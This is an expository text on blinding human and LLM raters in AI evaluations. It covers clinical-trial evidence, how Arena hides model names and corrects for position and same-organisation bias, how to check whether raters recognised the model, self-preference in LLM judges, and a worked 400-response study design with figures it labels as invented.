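Comparisons between different trials give a less clear answer. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that didn't. For subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), which is almost no average difference. Trials that blind their assessors may differ from the rest in other ways, and reports often leave unclear who was blinded, so a real effect could be hard to see. On the other hand, researchers may use both blinded and unblinded assessors mainly where they expect bias, so 0.64 could overstate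 the typical effect. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that blinding may matter less than people believe, but advise researchers to keep blinding.

The trials with two assessors better show whether knowing the treatment changes a judgement, because both assessors saw the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates this kind of evidence as moderate certainty and comparisons between trials as low certainty. But none of the 21 trials was a perfect test. In some, for instance, one assessor may have looked at the wound and the other at a photograph of it.

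The principle carries over to AI responses better than the numbers do. The effect of 0.23 standard deviations happens to be close to the quarter of a standard deviation by which author labels changed people's ratings in the Queneau experiment. But a doctor who runs a trial may badly want the treatment to work, while a paid annotator seldom cares which model wins, which would make the effect smaller for annotators. On the other hand, annotators tend to know less about the subject than a doctor does, which could make them rely more on a name. LLM judges have no counterpart in these trials, so the effect of labels on them has to be measured directly.

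A rater who doesn't know the model's name still needs the question and the relevant facts about the user, just as a blinded assessor in a clinical trial still examines the patient.

### How a public leaderboard hides the models' names

Arena, a website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, as the paper that introduced the site, *Chatbot Arena*, also describes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear straight after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count towards the ranking. Votes in the site's Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the two models themselves, don't count either.

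Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, such a model collects at least 1,000 votes unless the company withdraws it. If the company later releases the model, its score stays provisional until enough new votes come in.

A response can reveal which model wrote it, for example when a visitor asks. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes that the site discards votes on such responses. This rule is sensible but not quite neutral. If a model tends to name itself in casual chats and is unusually good at them, discarding those votes will lower its score a little.

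Names are harder to hide when the conversation continues after the vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, explains that two new models take over after each vote, and both receive the winning response as part of the conversation. About 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. The other 30% came from people who had already seen the names of earlier models and knew which one had written the response above the new answers.

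Google's Gemini models scored lower when LMArena counted these later votes as well as the first ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in later rounds if the previous winner was also a Gemini model. Voters may have preferred answers in the style of the one they had just chosen, or the models may have written better answers when continuing text like their own. Because the responses were not held fixed, we can't tell from the votes how much each explanation contributed.

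A similar pattern appeared in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment that turned 10% of one-to-one chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. The votes showed a bias towards the response on the left, and an advantage for models from the same organisation as the earlier turns. Since May 2026, Arena has counted these votes and corrected for both biases in several of its rankings. In the notation used earlier for order effects, the correction is roughly

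$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{left wins}) = (s_L - s_R) + b\,x + g\,(o_L - o_R)$$

Here $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the scores of the left and right models, and $x$ is 1 for a comparison inside a one-to-one chat and 0 otherwise. Each of $o_L$ and $o_R$ is 1 if the corresponding model's organisation also produced the earlier turns. Fitting this statistical model to the votes estimates $b$ and $g$, so the scores no longer include the two average effects.

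The second correction removes the advantage regardless of its cause. If models really are better at continuing text from their own company's models, it also removes a real difference in quality. That is probably right for a ranking of general ability, but wrong for someone who plans to use one company's models throughout a conversation.

*Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that no statistical technique can reliably remove bias once unblinded people have introduced it. Arena's corrections are a partial exception, because the site records which response was on the left and who wrote the earlier turns. It has no record of which voters recognised a model by its style, so it can't correct for that in the same way.

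### Checking that blinding held

Training material from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, distinguishes between whether a trial's researchers meant to blind the assessors and whether they succeeded. Deleting every model name from a rating task shows that the researchers meant to blind the raters, but not that they succeeded.

Asking raters to guess the author helps with the second. Suppose there are two possible authors, each wrote half of the responses, and a share $k$ of the guesses come from raters who really recognise the author. The rest are coin tosses. The share of correct guesses is then

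$$c = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2c - 1$$

If 60% of guesses are correct, raters recognised the author about 20% of the time. Multiplying that share by the effect of a visible label gives a rough estimate of the remaining bias. In the Queneau experiment, true labels made people 7.5 points less likely to choose GPT-4's version, so 20% recognition would leave a bias of about 1.5 points. This estimate assumes that recognising a style has the same effect as reading a name.

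Raters can guess correctly which model wrote a response without recognising it. If the more famous company's model usually gave the better answer, raters will beat chance by assuming that it always did. Comparing guesses among responses that received the same rating helps to rule this out. A rater who mistakes an obscure model for a famous one may be just as impressed as if the guess were right, so the researcher should record the name each rater guessed as well as whether it was correct.

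The question belongs at the end of the session because an earlier guess could influence the ratings, as it may have in the study by Zhu and colleagues. A few of the responses can be shown again so that people don't have to remember them.

LLM judges should guess who wrote a response in a separate conversation from the one where they rate it. Chance-level accuracy is less reassuring for them than for human raters, because a judge may prefer prose like its own even when it can't tell who wrote it.

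### Why hiding the name may not be enough

A model's style can identify it even when its name is hidden. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows that someone deliberately trying to identify models can trace replies to the model that wrote them. This is a risk for any anonymous leaderboard, but it doesn't show that ordinary voters recognise models or try to.

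Hiding names can make an LLM judge's preference for its own writing easier to see. In the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues, Gemini chose its own unlabelled posts nearly half the time, while the other two judges chose them between 7% and 12% of the time. Labelling the posts correctly brought Gemini's choices closer to the other judges', because all three marked down posts with Gemini's name. At least in this small experiment, hiding the names wasn't enough to make the comparison fair.

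Saraf and colleagues recommend hiding the names and using several judges. Ignoring each judge's verdicts on its own family's responses would also help. This directly removes a judge's preference for its own writing, but leaves fewer verdicts. It won't remove a preference that several families share, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

A researcher could go further and remove the style, most simply by stripping out headings, bullet points and bold type. But raters who see only the stripped version are rating a different response from the one the user received, and layout is often part of the answer. A table of doses for children of different weights is easier to use safely than the same numbers in a paragraph, and a Python program can stop working if it loses its indentation.

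Having another model rewrite every response in one style changes even more. Chae and colleagues did this with research proposals, which suited their purpose because they wanted to measure the effect of a label. It would be a problem when comparing the original writers, because the rewriting might repair a clumsy explanation or introduce a mistake. Rating a sample in both versions would show how much the rewriting changes the ratings. If the models rank in the same order in both versions, style probably isn't determining the ranking. If the order changes, the sample can't show whether the rewriting removed a bias or a real difference in clarity.

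A third approach is to adjust the scores and leave the responses unchanged. Arena offers style control, which adds features such as response length and amount of formatting to the statistical model that produces the ranking. But the adjustment applies equally to padding and substance. If one model writes longer answers because it covers risks that the other leaves out, correcting for length removes some of the credit it deserves.

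Raters who can't see the user's circumstances can miss real harm, as with the weight-loss advice. But raters who read about a history of anorexia may guess what the researchers expect them to find. Mixing in profiles that make no difference to the advice would make this harder to guess.

### Reporting ratings with and without the disputed context

Reasonable people disagree about whether some kinds of context should affect ratings, such as a user's unverified claim to be a nurse or the name of a model with a good record. In these cases, a researcher can collect ratings with and without the context and publish both averages and the difference between them. Readers can then use the average that fits their own view. Collecting both sets of ratings roughly doubles the cost, although a random sample of responses may be enough to estimate the difference.

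The researcher should choose the main figure before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company could publish whichever average makes its model look best. For a leaderboard, the natural choice is the rating given without names. For a safety test of advice to vulnerable people, it is the rating given with the user's circumstances, reported alongside the rating given without them to show how the advice looks to someone who doesn't know the circumstances.

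One group of people should usually rate the response with the context and another group without it. Asking the same people to rate it before and after seeing the context would be cheaper, but some would stick to their first rating to avoid seeming inconsistent, and others would take the new information as a hint that their rating should change. An LLM judge can avoid both problems by giving each rating in a fresh conversation.

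### A worked design with 400 responses

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether seeing the developer's name affects how people rate an AI's health advice. Raters decide whether each of 400 responses is acceptable. Half come from a famous developer's model and half from an obscure developer's model. Raters see no names in one context and the true names in the other.

Three people rate each response in each context, which takes 400 × 2 × 3 = 2,400 judgments. With 30 responses per person, the study needs 80 people, randomly split into two groups of 40. Everyone rates 15 responses from each developer in a random order, so a strict rater is equally strict with both. Near the end of the session, each person also sees three of their earliest responses again. These hidden repeats add 240 judgments, bringing the total to 2,640, or $1,320 at 50 cents each. Finally, the 40 people who saw no names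 each guess the developer of ten responses, for 400 guesses.

The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Developer | Acceptable, no names | Acceptable, names shown | Rating shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 72% | 78% | +6 points |
| Obscure | 70% | 64% | −6 points |
| Famous minus obscure | 2 points | 14 points | +12 points |

The famous developer's lead grows from 2 points to 14 when raters see the developers' names. The overall rating shift is still zero, because 71% of the 400 responses are rated acceptable in each context. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would therefore wrongly conclude that names don't matter.

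To see how much of that growth could be chance, suppose two people who rate the same response in the same context disagree 24% of the time. The average variance of a single label is half of that, 0.12. Each of the four percentages rests on 600 judgments, so the standard error of the 12-point change is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.12}{600}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. It would be somewhat wider if names sway some people much more than others. Resampling whole raters, instead of single judgments, would allow for that.

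The study has about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point change in the lead, but it could easily miss a smaller one. To be equally likely to detect a 4-point change, it would need about four times as many judgments, preferably from more people rather than longer sessions.

The flip rate gives different information. Suppose a person who saw no names and a person who saw them disagree about the same response 27% of the time, 3 points more often than two people in the same context do. This excess equals the average squared change, so it would be only 0.36 points if the names had moved every response by exactly 6 points. The names must therefore have moved some responses much further. With 400 responses, the excess is uncertain by a point or two in either direction.

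The hidden repeats help explain the 24% disagreement between raters. If raters changed their own answer on 24 of the 240 repeats, or 10%, much of the disagreement comes from raters having different standards, and clearer criteria might reduce it. If they changed their answer on 55, or 23%, they disagree with themselves almost as often as with one another. In that case, the instructions may be confusing, the raters may be tired, or the responses may be close to the borderline.

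The guesses show whether the column without names can be trusted. Suppose 232 of the 400 are correct, or 58%. By the formula above, raters recognised the developer about 16% of the time. Let $t$ be the famous developer's lead among people who have no idea who wrote the responses, and $E$ what knowing the names adds to it. Then

$$t + 0.16E = 2, \qquad t + E = 14$$

which gives $E \approx 14.3$ and $t \approx -0.3$. Recognition could account for the whole 2-point lead that remained without names. The correction is rough, because with 400 guesses the share who recognised the developer could be anywhere from about 6% to 26%. Still, nobody should use this study to claim that the famous developer's advice is better.

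To make the result easier to interpret, a doctor could mark, before the ratings begin, which responses a layperson can easily check. Comparing how much the names change ratings of those responses and of the rest would test whether raters use reputation reasonably.

With an LLM judge, the same design needs no groups of people. The judge rates every response twice in each context, always in a new conversation, which takes 400 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 judgments. The researcher can then measure repeat noise on the full set.
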